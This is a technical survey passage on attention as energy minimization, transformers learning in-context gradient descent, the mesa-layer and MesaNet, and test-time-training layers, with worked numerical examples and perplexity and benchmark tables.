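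Choosing another energy does not generally solve this. If attention's output were the gradient of a smooth function of the query, the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the query would be symmetric. When the values are unrelated to the keys, that matrix is usually not symmetric, and in those cases no such function exists.

In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) show that an attention layer performs exactly one gradient step if some of its matrices are shared. Attention layers normally run several heads in parallel, each with its own query, key, value and output matrices. The output matrix maps the head's result back to the size of the token's vector, and the layer adds the results from all heads to that vector. If each head uses one matrix for both keys and values, and another for both queries and outputs,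 this addition is a gradient descent step of size one on the negative of a sum of smooth maxima. Standard transformers learn all four matrices separately.

Xu and colleagues' energy has no ½‖q‖² term because the layer adds to the token's vector instead of replacing it. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) derives softmax attention differently, from Helmholtz free energy and elastic potential energy. Since several energies lead to the same softmax formula, the formula alone does not determine what a layer minimizes. This makes it harder to treat any such energy as a mesa-objective.

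A standard layer also takes only one step, and more steps might not help. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained single attention layers to remove noise. Each prompt contained clean vectors from a random source, such as a sphere or a set of clusters, and another vector from the same source with Gaussian noise added. The layer had to estimate the noisy vector's original value. If all clean vectors have the same length, a softmax layer with β equal to one over the noise variance approaches the best possible estimate as the number of clean examples grows. Training produced essentially this solution. It corresponds to a single step on a Hopfield-type energy with the clean vectors as stored patterns, and that step gave better estimates than continuing until the state reached a stored pattern or another minimum.

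The two-pattern example shows why. Suppose the true vector is equally likely to be (1, 0) or (0, 1), and noise with variance 1/8 turned it into (0.6, 0.4). The probability that it was (1, 0) is then 0.832, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two patterns weighted by their probabilities, (0.832, 0.168). One update with β = 8 gives exactly this estimate. It reduces the expected squared error from 0.387 to 0.280, but a second update raises the error to 0.333 because the state moves too close to the likelier pattern. Both updates lower the energy, but in this task a single update gives a better estimate than minimizing the energy fully.

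Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over all tokens, while those in higher layers average over subsets.

Finally, one layer's output passes through a feedforward network and then into layers with different matrices. Each layer would have its own energy, so a step that lowers one layer's energy might not lower the next layer's. Even if all layers shared the same weights, Hoover, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Transformer*, see no reason to expect an ordinary transformer to settle at a fixed point.

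### Building a whole block from one energy

Hoover and colleagues therefore started with an energy and derived the block from it. Their Energy Transformer applies a single block repeatedly to a set of tokens, such as image patches, and each step moves the tokens down the gradient of one energy function of all the tokens. The first part of this function is a negated sum of smooth maxima, which is low when each token's query matches the keys of a few other tokens. The second part is low when each token resembles some of the learned patterns, and its gradient replaces the feedforward network.

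In Hopfield's setting the patterns are fixed, but in the Energy Transformer every token supplies both a query and a key, and both change as the token is updated. The gradient for a token therefore has two attention terms. The first resembles ordinary attention and moves the token according to the keys that match its query. The second, which ordinary attention lacks, moves it according to the queries of the tokens that attend to it. This second term roughly doubles the computation for attention. Hoover and colleagues prove that with both terms the energy never rises in continuous time, although their implementation takes small discrete steps.

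The network was trained to fill in images with half the patches hidden. After 12 steps it reproduced textures such as dog fur well but could miss larger structure, in one case failing to complete both eyes of a dog. Early on, most of the signal to the hidden patches came from attention, and the learned patterns later sharpened the result. The network also had the best score in 11 of 16 comparisons on detecting anomalous nodes in graphs, such as fraudulent accounts. In classifying whole graphs, it had the best accuracy on seven of eight datasets. These results are respectable, but none of the tasks was language modelling.

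The design does not carry over directly to next-token prediction, because the second attention term would let later tokens change earlier ones. *NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) gives each token its own energy, which depends only on that token and earlier ones, and moves the token along the gradient of that energy alone. The resulting block closely resembles a GPT block with its attention and feedforward parts in parallel. NRGPT handles nested arithmetic and can model Shakespeare and general web text.

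Each token's energy function changes while the tokens before it are still being updated, so Dehmamy and colleagues' proof that the updates lower the energy applies only once the earlier tokens have stopped changing. The proof also requires a restricted form for the learned matrix that scales the steps. The researchers checked that the energy decreases under such conditions, but report that these conditions do not necessarily give the best models. A network can thus have an explicit energy function and still predict text better when its updates do not reliably lower that energy.

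Xu and colleagues kept most of the transformer but replaced its layers with tied versions that are exact gradient steps. They trained models with around a hundred million parameters on web text and compared them with standard Llama-style models. Tying the matrices removed about half the attention parameters and raised perplexity only slightly. Taking a second step inside each layer, with the context held fixed, consistently lowered perplexity, and some attention variants with two steps outperformed the standard model. With three or more steps, the gains were inconsistent. They suspect that training through more steps is difficult, since up to eight steps helped on a synthetic problem.

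Applying the same residual layer twice brought little or no gain, so extra computation alone does not explain why the second step helps. But training adapts the weights to the number of steps a layer takes, and the comparison does not show whether the second step helps because it lowers the energy.

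## Learned gradient descent in transformers and the mesa-layer, 2022 to 2025

In the layers described so far, the designers chose the inner step. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zürich and Google reported that a small transformer can learn such a step through training, without anyone building it into the architecture. A year later, they used this finding to design the mesa-layer, which replaces the single step with an exact solution.

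### Learning from examples in the prompt

The research began with in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and then gives another English word, a language model can often translate it, although its slow weights don't change. It is not obvious how the network learns the task from the examples.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied in-context learning on small linear regression problems. Most of their prompts contained ten examples, each pairing a vector x of ten numbers with a single number y. A linear rule, drawn at random for each prompt, determined y from x. The network then received another x and had to predict its y.

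They removed the softmax and showed that, with suitable slow weights, one attention layer gives the same prediction as a linear model after one gradient step on the examples. They then trained a layer on the same task. It had the same loss as the hand-built layer, including on inputs of a different scale from those in training, and gave almost identical predictions. After correcting for differences in scaling that don't affect the output, they could mix the trained and hand-built weights without raising the loss. This is strong evidence that the two layers use the same algorithm, because mixing the weights of networks that work differently usually raises the loss.

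According to *Context Collapse* (2026), *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gives a theoretical version of this result by showing that the best possible single layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. In this method, a matrix rescales the gradient so that the step is longer in some directions than in others.

Von Oswald and colleagues called their trained networks mesa-optimizers, borrowing the term from the 2019 safety paper. They conjectured that in-context learning generally works by taking gradient steps on an implicit loss, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

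### Proposition 1

The regression task made things easy for the network. Training directly rewarded learning from examples, and each token already combined an input with its answer. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore switched to next-token prediction. Their tokens were vectors s₁, s₂, and so on, and in the simplest task a hidden matrix mapped each vector to the next. A network can predict such a sequence by estimating the matrix from the transitions it has seen, which means finding a W with a low value of

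L(W) = ½‖s₂ − Ws₁‖² + … + ½‖sₜ − Wsₜ₋₁‖².

Proposition 1 concerns tokens with three parts: an initial prediction W₀sₜ, the current vector sₜ and the previous vector sₜ₋₁. It states that there are slow weights with which one head of linear attention changes the initial prediction to

(W₀ − η∇L(W₀))sₜ

and leaves the other two parts alone. This is the prediction of a linear model that started at W₀ and took one gradient step on all the transitions so far. Writing out the gradient shows how attention can compute it. The new prediction is W₀sₜ plus the sum, over all i from 2 to t, of

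η(sᵢ − W₀sᵢ₋₁)(sᵢ₋₁ᵀsₜ).

The current vector sₜ serves as the query, each earlier vector sᵢ₋₁ as a key, and the scaled error η(sᵢ − W₀sᵢ₋₁) as the value. Fixed matrices can extract all three from the tokens. The step size η and the starting point W₀ are part of the slow weights, so the outer loop can learn them. If W₀ is zero, the layer is an additive memory that stores each vector under its predecessor.

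Suppose the vectors are single numbers and the hidden rule halves each one to get the next, giving 1, 0.5, 0.25. With W₀ = 0, the gradient is −(0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5) = −0.625. A step of size 0.8 moves W to 0.5, and the layer correctly predicts 0.125. But if the sequence is 2, 1, 0.5, the gradient is −2.5, so the same step size gives W = 2 and the layer predicts 1 instead of 0.25. The right step size depends on the numbers in the context, but the slow weights fix one value for all sequences, so training can only find the value that works best on average.

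### What the trained networks computed

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a single linear attention layer on tokens that already contained sₜ and sₜ₋₁. The trained weights showed the pattern of Proposition 1, and the layer's error matched that of one gradient step with the best η and W₀.

Networks with six such layers were harder to interpret. The researchers could describe each trained head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200, and could mix this compressed version with the original almost without loss. But they could not easily recognize the resulting formula as a known algorithm, so they used probes, simple linear models trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations.

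Their theory suggested what to look for. Proposition 2 shows that a stack of linear attention layers can gradually compute a corrected version of the current input,

(H + I/λ)⁻¹sₜ,

where H is the sum of sᵢsᵢᵀ over the earlier vectors, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. With the corrected input, a single gradient step gives the exact least-squares prediction. The probes could read both this corrected input and the next vector more accurately in later layers and in longer contexts. An algorithm built from Proposition 2 also had almost the same error after k steps as a trained network with k layers, although the researchers had tuned it only for low error and not to imitate the network.

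Von Oswald and colleagues then trained standard transformers, with softmax attention and feedforward layers, on tokens that contained only sₜ. Such a network has to combine consecutive vectors before it can learn from the transitions between them, a step they call token binding. At position 50, a probe on the first layer's output recovered vector 49 almost perfectly, but not older ones. In another task, each token revealed only part of the system's state, so several earlier tokens were useful for prediction, and the probe recovered vectors 46 to 49. The first layer's attention went almost entirely to the current and previous tokens.

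The later layers behaved almost linearly. If the vectors had enough dimensions, the researchers could replace the softmax attention in any one of these layers with linear attention trained to imitate it, and the network's error hardly changed. This counts against another explanation of in-context learning, the induction head, which finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and predicts what followed them. An induction head needs a strongly nonlinear softmax to pick out the best match. It also predicts these sequences less well as the number of dimensions grows, whereas a least-squares fit loses little accuracy. Both explanations start with the same token binding and differ only in what happens afterwards.

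Token binding also explains why the networks did worse than they could have on regression examples. After training on the vector sequences, they received these examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, and so on. They improved with more examples, but less than they could have, and at first they briefly got worse. Binding every neighbouring pair correctly links x₁ to y₁, but also links y₁ to the unrelated x₂. A least-squares fit to all neighbouring pairs had a similar error curve.

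The evidence for the deeper networks is still weaker than for the single layer, whose weights match the construction. A probe can show that the activations contain a quantity, but it can't show that later layers use it, and different algorithms can have the same error.

### When training leads to a gradient step

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked when training on next-token prediction must lead to Proposition 1. They analyzed one layer of linear attention on sequences xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W is diagonal with complex entries of absolute value one, so it rotates each coordinate without changing its size. They also assumed infinitely small training steps, a loss averaged over all possible sequences, and slow weights that start in a diagonal pattern.

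Under these assumptions, training converges to one gradient step on the least-squares loss if the first vector, x₁, satisfies a symmetry condition and certain higher moments are finite. The symmetry condition requires an average of zero for every product of up to four different coordinates of x₁ in which one coordinate appears to the first power and the others to any power. Both requirements hold, for example, if the coordinates are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero and finite moments. The symmetry works by keeping the training gradient at zero for the off-diagonal weights, which preserves the diagonal pattern.

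This step may still predict badly. If the coordinates of x₁ come from a standard normal distribution, training converges to the gradient step, but Zheng and colleagues prove that the layer cannot recover the true sequence. The problem is the same as in the halving example. In a long sequence, the interference between coordinates averages out, and the layer predicts each coordinate's correct value multiplied by a fixed constant and by the square of that coordinate's size. When the sizes vary, no constant makes every prediction correct. Zheng and colleagues give a stronger condition on the moments of x₁ that is necessary and sufficient for correct prediction.

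They also prove that without the symmetry condition, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent on this loss. So even with one linear layer, the learned algorithm depends on the data. Their proofs do not cover ordinary random initialization, although their simulations with it supported the theory.

### Do language models do this?

Pretrained language models are much larger than these networks, use softmax attention and learn from ordinary text. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes the gradient-descent explanation for relying on linear attention, regression tasks and a special token format. The linearization and token-binding experiments address part of this criticism, but only for synthetic sequences.

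Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that even if some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task, language models do not necessarily do so when they learn in context. The earlier regression networks had trained on the same kind of task that researchers later tested them on. Von Oswald and colleagues' switch to next-token prediction removed the explicit training on examples, but each network still trained on only one family of sequences.

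Shen and colleagues also argue that the 2022 construction does not resemble a real model. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. This objection is fairly weak, because only the product of the key and query matrices matters, as the 2022 paper notes, and two dense matrices can have the same product as two sparse ones.

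The order of the examples is a better test. Batch gradient descent averages over all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with order-sensitive optimizers. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, but learned optimizers can depend on order too. In a language model each token has access only to earlier tokens, and von Oswald and colleagues point out that stacking several layers built as in Proposition 1 under this restriction gives a biased algorithm instead of ordinary gradient descent. The false links from token binding also change with the order.

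Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on up to eight examples from four datasets. They fine-tuned either all of LLaMA or the value matrix of a single layer. The fine-tuned models ranked next tokens differently from the model with examples in its prompt, and were usually less accurate. Full fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight news examples and 69% with 512, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples.

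These results are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning. They provide less evidence about a small linear model that exists only in the activations, as in Proposition 1, because fine-tuning a value matrix does not reproduce such a model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models, and conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. None of these experiments found a gradient step inside a pretrained language model. *Context Collapse* still lists gradient descent alongside a competing account, Bayesian inference, in which the network uses the examples to infer which of the tasks from its training applies.

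### Deriving the mesa-layer

If a transformer needs many layers to approximate a least-squares fit, a layer that computes the fit directly might replace several of them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer in 2023 partly to test this prediction. Its memory at token t is the matrix W that minimizes

½‖v₁ − Wk₁‖² + … + ½‖vₜ − Wkₜ‖² + (1/2λ)‖W‖².

A delta-rule layer takes one step on the error for the latest token, whereas this objective covers every token so far. The last term, which penalizes large weights, makes this a ridge regression and ensures a unique solution. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

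(Wk₁ − v₁)k₁ᵀ + … + (Wkₜ − vₜ)kₜᵀ + W/λ = 0.

Let G be the sum of all vᵢkᵢᵀ and H the sum of all kᵢkᵢᵀ. The equation becomes W(H + I/λ) = G, so

W = G(H + I/λ)⁻¹.

G is the ordinary additive memory, and H records how the keys overlap. When λ is very small, the penalty dominates and W is approximately λG, which is linear attention apart from the scale.

In the earlier example with two overlapping keys, the layer must store 1 at a = (1, 0) and 0 at b = (0.6, 0.8). G is (1, 0), and H has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). With a negligible penalty, W = GH⁻¹ = (1, −0.75). Reading at a returns 1, and reading at b returns 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so both values are correct. The additive rule returned 0.6 at b, and the delta rule returned 0.64 at a. With a penalty of λ = 1, the readings would be about 0.45 at a and 0.16 at b.

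One can also leave the additive memory unchanged and correct the query. Since Wq = G(H + I/λ)⁻¹q, reading W with q gives the same result as reading G with q* = (H + I/λ)⁻¹q. For the query b, again without the penalty, q* is (0, 1.25). Its dot product is 1 with b and 0 with a, so the two memories do not interfere.

The exact fit does not raise the capacity limit of a linear memory, and it is not always better than the delta rule. If the value at a key changes from 1 to 3, the delta rule with β = 1 returns 3, but the least-squares fit returns their average, 2, because its objective weights old and new tokens equally. To replace outdated values, a mesa-layer needs some way of forgetting.

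The synthetic tasks did not require forgetting, because the hidden rule stayed the same throughout a sequence. A network with one softmax layer, for token binding, and one mesa-layer predicted better than a standard transformer with seven attention layers. This fits von Oswald and colleagues' account of the deeper transformers, but the comparison favoured the mesa-layer because it uses least squares, the natural way to estimate a linear system.

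### An exact update that must run in sequence

Solving the regression from scratch at every token would be wasteful. Each token adds only one outer product to H, so the layer can update the inverse directly. Write R for (H + I/λ)⁻¹, which starts at λI. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives

R ← R − (Rk)(Rk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀRk).

This method is known as recursive least squares. In terms of W, the update is

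W ← W + (v − Wk)(Rk)ᵀ / (1 + kᵀRk),

with the old R on the right-hand side. It resembles the delta rule, but the correction runs along Rk instead of k. In the two-key example, R is small in directions that earlier keys have covered and large in new ones. When b arrives, W is (1, 0) and the error is −0.6. With a negligible penalty, the correction direction, including the denominator, is (0, 1.25). Adding −0.6 times this vector gives (1, −0.75). Because the direction is orthogonal to a, the value stored there doesn't change.

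This saves memory when the network is in use but makes training slow. An additive memory is a sum, so a computer can process different parts of a text separately and add the results. In the mesa-layer, each update of R divides by a quantity that contains the previous R, so the layer has to process tokens one after another. Graphics processors are fast mainly because they multiply large matrices in parallel, and this recursion leaves most of that capacity unused.

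Forgetting also makes the computation numerically unstable, because the penalty in this recursion fades along with the old tokens. In later tests with 400 million parameters, the original layer trained about ten times slower than its successor. Its perplexity was also about 3.2 points higher, which von Oswald and colleagues attribute to the lack of forget gates.

### MesaNet

That successor is the mesa-layer in *MesaNet* (2025), which its developers presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It keeps two running matrices,

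G ← γG + βvkᵀ,  H ← γH + βkkᵀ,

where γ determines how much of the old content remains and β how strongly the new token counts. The layer computes both from the current token. It never forms W or an inverse. For each query it solves the linear system (H + Λ)q* = q, where Λ is a learned penalty matrix, and returns Gq*.

The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which improves an approximate solution step by step and uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. The product of H and a vector p is a sum of terms kᵢ(kᵢᵀp), with older terms discounted. This is gated linear attention with the keys also serving as values, so existing parallel code can compute it for many tokens at once. The separate penalty Λ is not discounted, which keeps the solver stable however strongly the layer discounts older terms.

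With zero solver steps, q* equals q, and the layer is gated linear attention. The table shows the effect of further steps in the two-key example, with no forgetting, no penalty, and the solver starting at q.

| Solver steps | Read at a (correct: 1) | Read at b (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first step worsens the reading at *a* but lowers the total squared error. In exact arithmetic, the method needs at most as many steps as the keys have dimensions, which is two here and 128 in the language models. Those models normally used 30 steps. The inner optimization adjusts the query, as in a Hopfield network, but the result is the same as reading from the best W. Training determines the keys, values and gates, so the model learns its inner objectives but not its optimizer.

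Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with about one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens from the SlimPajama text dataset. They used the same data order and the same architecture outside the sequence layer for all models, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The differences in perplexity were small. On held-out SlimPajama text, MesaNet reached 10.83, compared with 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet (which combines the delta rule with forgetting), 10.99 for gated linear attention and 11.01 for the delta rule alone. Averaged over six text collections, MesaNet scored 13.79, roughly matching the transformer, and Gated DeltaNet scored 13.87.

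The models differed more clearly on tasks that depend on the context. The recall tests measure how well a model retrieves facts from the prompt. The reasoning column covers benchmarks where a longer attention window improves performance, and the last column gives accuracy on unscrambling words after 100 examples. All scores are percentages.

| Sequence layer | In-context recall | Reasoning with longer context | Word unscrambling |
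|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 39.64 | 44.34 | 7.29 |
| DeltaNet | 40.46 | 43.86 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.54 | 44.84 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 41.79 | 45.03 | 10.10 |
| Softmax attention, last 1,024 tokens | 40.84 | 45.68 | 6.66 |
| Softmax attention, full context | 52.27 | 45.54 | 6.98 |

MesaNet had the best recall of the recurrent models, but it led DeltaNet by only 1.3 points and trailed the transformer by more than ten. A better fit cannot recover details that a fixed-size matrix no longer has room to store. The transformer also did better at translation from examples. On a set of other common-sense benchmarks, all the models scored about the same. Von Oswald and colleagues note that attention restricted to the last four tokens could be competitive on many of these benchmarks, so they probably test memory very little.

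The models also differed in how well they predicted at different points in the text, which average perplexity does not show. Most of the recurrent models predicted better than the transformer over roughly the first 64 tokens, and MesaNet kept its advantage beyond 512, but the transformer was better later in the text. This is a drawback for recurrent layers because their savings in memory and computation matter most in long texts. On texts of 32,000 tokens, far beyond the training length of 2,048, MesaNet did about as well as Gated DeltaNet, while DeltaNet and the full transformer failed. But attention limited to the last 1,024 tokens was also competitive at this length, so good perplexity there does not show that a model uses distant information.

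The exact fit also requires more computation, with k solver steps taking roughly k times as many arithmetic operations as gated linear attention. The layer's training speed remained competitive, but von Oswald and colleagues consider the extra computation at test time the model's biggest shortcoming.

Some queries need fewer than 30 steps. In each layer, the systems of one or two heads became harder to solve as the text grew longer, while most of the others stayed easy. When the solver stopped as soon as its error fell below 10⁻⁴, the trained model performed as well as before with an average of about nine steps. Reducing the number of steps equally for all heads made predictions worse, especially late in the text, where the hard systems need more steps. This suggests that the network relies on accurate solutions to its inner problems, but part of the decline may have occurred because the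 network was trained with 30 steps and had not adapted to fewer.

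## Test-time-training layers, 2023 to 2025

The mesa-layer keeps a linear memory and computes its best fit exactly. Yu Sun and his co-authors instead kept the plain gradient step and let the memory be any small model, including a neural network.

The idea came from work on distribution shift, where a model faces data unlike its training data. In 2020, Sun and others proposed test-time training, in which the model trains briefly on each test example before making its prediction. The example has no label, so the model trains on a self-supervised task, such as reconstructing the input from a corrupted copy, in the hope that this also improves the prediction.

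In 2023, Sun and colleagues applied this procedure within a single input. They treated its tokens as training examples and replaced each attention layer with a small model that trains on them.

### Letting training choose the inner task

Training on a self-supervised task helps only if it also improves performance on the main task. Researchers had looked for such tasks by intuition and trial and error. Sun and colleagues objected that this relies on human ingenuity, which does not grow with more data and computation, so they let the outer loop learn what the task should be.

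The simplest inner task would be to reconstruct a token x from a corrupted version of itself. The layer described by Sun and colleagues in 2024 instead uses learned projections of x as both the input and the target. The input is the key k, which has fewer dimensions than x and so omits some of its information. The target is the value v, because not everything in x may be worth remembering. The inner loss is ‖f(k; W) − v‖², where f is the inner model with weights W, and the layer's output is f(q; W), where q is the query.

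Most earlier work on learning to learn needed many separate datasets or tasks, which are hard to collect in the millions. Test-time-training layers treat each text as a dataset, so an ordinary training corpus is enough.

The inner loss measures the memory's output at the keys k, but the rest of the network receives only its output at the queries q. A memory could fit every key perfectly and return useless outputs at the queries, or fit the keys badly and return useful ones. Researchers tested in 2026 whether trained layers depend on their inner loss. Some later designs drop the local task and update on the next-token loss instead.

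### The inner model and its settings

Sun and colleagues built two versions. The inner model is a square matrix in TTT-Linear and a two-layer network in TTT-MLP, whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. With 64-dimensional keys, the matrix has 4,096 fast weights and the network has 32,768, not counting a small number of other parameters.

For stability, both versions wrap the inner model in the same way:

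f(k) = k + LN(g(k)),

where g is the matrix or the two-layer network. LN stands for layer normalization, which rescales a vector so that its components have a standard average and spread. This keeps the output from growing as the weights change. Adding k, a residual connection, means that g only has to supply the difference between the value and the key.

The outer loop also learns the starting weights W₀ and a rule for the step size:

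η(x) = η_base σ(θ_lr · x).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the layer can take almost no step on one token and a full step on another. Sun and colleagues tried four values of η_base from 0.01 to 10 and chose the largest that kept training stable, which was 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP.

### Mini-batches

A layer that takes a separate gradient step for every token has to process tokens one after another, as the original mesa-layer did. It could instead compute every gradient at the initial weights W₀, all in parallel, but then the memory is never more than one gradient step from W₀, however long the text.

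As a compromise, TTT layers split the text into mini-batches of 16 tokens. Within a mini-batch, the layer computes all the gradients using the weights from the end of the previous mini-batch. It still adds the steps one token at a time, so the output for the fifth token is computed with weights that include the steps for the first five.

The earlier example with two overlapping keys shows the drawback of this compromise. The layer must store 1 at a = (1, 0) and 0 at b = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose it uses a plain linear memory, starts at zero and takes steps of size one on half the squared error. If both tokens fall in the same mini-batch, the layer computes both errors before writing anything. At b the memory returns the correct value 0, so the layer makes no correction. The result is W = (1, 0), which returns 0.6 at b, exactly as under the additive rule. If b falls in the next mini-batch, the layer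 computes its error after the write at a, and W becomes (0.64, −0.48), as under the delta rule. The mini-batch size therefore determines how often the layer computes errors from an updated memory.

### Turning small updates into matrix products

Mini-batches alone do not make the layer fast. Computing sixteen gradients takes sixteen separate outer products, each as large as W, whereas graphics processors handle matrix products best. Sun and colleagues therefore rearranged the computation into what they call the dual form.

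For a plain linear memory with a fixed step size η and half the squared error as its loss, let W₀ now stand for the weights at the start of the mini-batch. The output at its t-th token is

yₜ = W₀qₜ + η(v₁ − W₀k₁)(k₁ᵀqₜ) + … + η(vₜ − W₀kₜ)(kₜᵀqₜ).

This has the same form as the sum in Proposition 1, with errors in the role of attention's values. If the matrices K, V and Q hold the mini-batch's keys, values and queries as columns, the computation takes four steps:

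1. Multiply W₀ by K and subtract the result from V, which gives all the errors.
2. Multiply Kᵀ by Q, which gives every dot product between a key and a query, and set to zero those where the key comes after the query.
3. Multiply the errors by these dot products and by η, and add W₀Q, which gives all the outputs.
4. Multiply the errors by Kᵀ and by η, and add W₀, which gives the weights for the next mini-batch.

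The dual form produces the same outputs without computing the intermediate weights, and it made training more than five times faster on Google's TPUs. It requires extra operations whose number grows with the square of the mini-batch size, but with 16 tokens they take little compute. A similar rearrangement works for TTT-MLP.

### Linear and softmax attention as special cases

The first of two theorems connecting these layers to attention gives the exact conditions for the equivalence with linear attention mentioned earlier: the inner model is linear, has no normalization or residual connection, and starts at W₀ = 0, and the layer takes steps of size ½ on the loss ‖Wk − v‖² with the whole text as one batch. With one token per mini-batch instead, the same layer is DeltaNet, the delta-rule layer of 2021.

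The theorem also holds in practice. In the 2023 experiments on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the test-time-training version reached 72.8% accuracy and the matching linear attention reached 73.0%. In a language model with 125 million parameters, both had a perplexity of 15.23.

The other theorem concerns softmax attention. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, an old statistical method, predicts the output at a point q as a weighted average of the known outputs:

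f(q) = [κ(q, k₁)v₁ + … + κ(q, kₜ)vₜ] / [κ(q, k₁) + … + κ(q, kₜ)].

The kernel κ measures how similar two points are. If κ(q, k) = exp(kᵀq), the weights are softmax weights and the estimator is self-attention.

This estimator is nonparametric: it has no weights W to adjust, and "training" it only adds another example to a list. Sun and colleagues define a TTT layer broadly enough to include it, as any layer built around a learner that can train on a token and make a prediction. But they acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the kernel version does not solve an optimization problem. The theorem therefore makes softmax attention a TTT layer without giving it an inner optimizer, so TTT layers in this broad sense include some that have no built-in optimizer.

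Starting from linear attention, Sun and colleagues added their changes one by one to the model with 125 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention as published in 2020 | 15.91 |
| Without its normalizer and feature map | 15.23 |
| Equivalent TTT layer | 15.23 |
| + learned starting weights | 15.27 |
| + layer normalization and residual connection | 14.05 |
| + mini-batches of 16 tokens instead of 2,048 | 12.35 |
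| + learned step size | 11.99 |
| + Mamba's surrounding architecture | 11.09 |

Learned starting weights made the result slightly worse, but the later versions did not train stably without them. Smaller mini-batches brought the largest gain, and reducing them below 16 lowered perplexity further but made the layer slower. One would expect this if checking the memory before writing to it helps. But the table, like the earlier comparison of the additive and delta rules, does not isolate the cause.

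### Results at 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters

The first tests of a neural network as the memory used images. In 2023, Sun and colleagues divided each ImageNet picture into 196 patches. The version of their method with a two-layer network classified 74.6% of the pictures correctly, compared with 73.2% for standard linear attention and 76.5% for softmax attention, and needed about one and a half times as much computation as linear attention. They expected little from such a short sequence, because 196 examples are few for training a neural network. When they used individual pixels as tokens, about 50,000 per picture, their method was far more accurate than linear attention and needed less computation. An ordinary transformer could not run on sequences of that length.

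In language experiments in 2024, Sun and colleagues compared TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP with two baselines: a Llama-style transformer and Mamba, which was then one of the most popular recurrent networks. They trained models of four sizes, from 125 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens to 1.3 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens. They used the Pile, a large collection of documents, with contexts of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and a collection of books with contexts from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

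With 2,000 tokens of context on the Pile, TTT-Linear, Mamba and the transformer performed about equally well for the same amount of training computation. TTT-MLP had a lower perplexity than TTT-Linear at every model size, but its extra computation cancelled the advantage. At 8,000 tokens, both TTT layers beat Mamba. The transformer still reached a good perplexity, but needed more computation to do so. Results on the books were similar, with Mamba slightly ahead of TTT-Linear at 2,000 tokens and behind both TTT layers at 32,000.

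Sun and colleagues found the clearest difference when they measured perplexity at each position in the books. Later tokens should be easier to predict because more text precedes them. Perplexity kept falling up to 32,000 tokens for the transformer and both TTT layers, but Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. TTT-MLP did worse than TTT-Linear early in the text and better later, as one would expect if a larger memory helps only when there is enough to store. All the models used the same amount of computation in training, but the transformer needed 2.8 times as much as the others at inference.

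These models are small by the standards of 2026, and Mamba has had stronger successors. In practice, TTT-MLP's running time also rose much more than its number of arithmetic operations, because the processor spent so long moving fast weights in and out of memory. TTT-Linear did not have this problem. On TPUs with 2,000 tokens of context, one training step took 0.27 seconds, compared with 0.30 for the transformer. Sun and colleagues left open whether any neural-network memory would be worth the time it took to run.

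### Why small batches waste the hardware

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, traced the problem to the mini-batches. TTT layers often used less than 5% of a graphics processor's arithmetic capacity, and a simple calculation shows why. Multiplying an h-by-h weight matrix by b token vectors takes 2h²b operations. At two bytes per number, the processor also has to move 2h² bytes for the matrix and 4hb bytes for the vectors going in and coming out. The number of operations per byte is therefore

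2h²b / (2h² + 4hb),

which is always below both b and h/2. An Nvidia H100 processor needs about 290 operations per byte to stay fully occupied. With h = 64 and b = 16, the ratio is about 11. A much larger matrix with h = 768 raises it only to 15 if b stays at 16, but with 2,048 tokens it reaches 323. Both the matrix and the batch have to be large.

Programmers can avoid some of this traffic with custom code that keeps the fast weights in the processor's small on-chip memory. Such code takes a long time to develop and works poorly for large neural-network memories, whose parts depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues instead enlarged the batches to between 2,048 and about a million tokens, a method they called large-chunk test-time training (LaCT). It used up to 70% of an Nvidia A100's capacity with a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

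### How LaCT works

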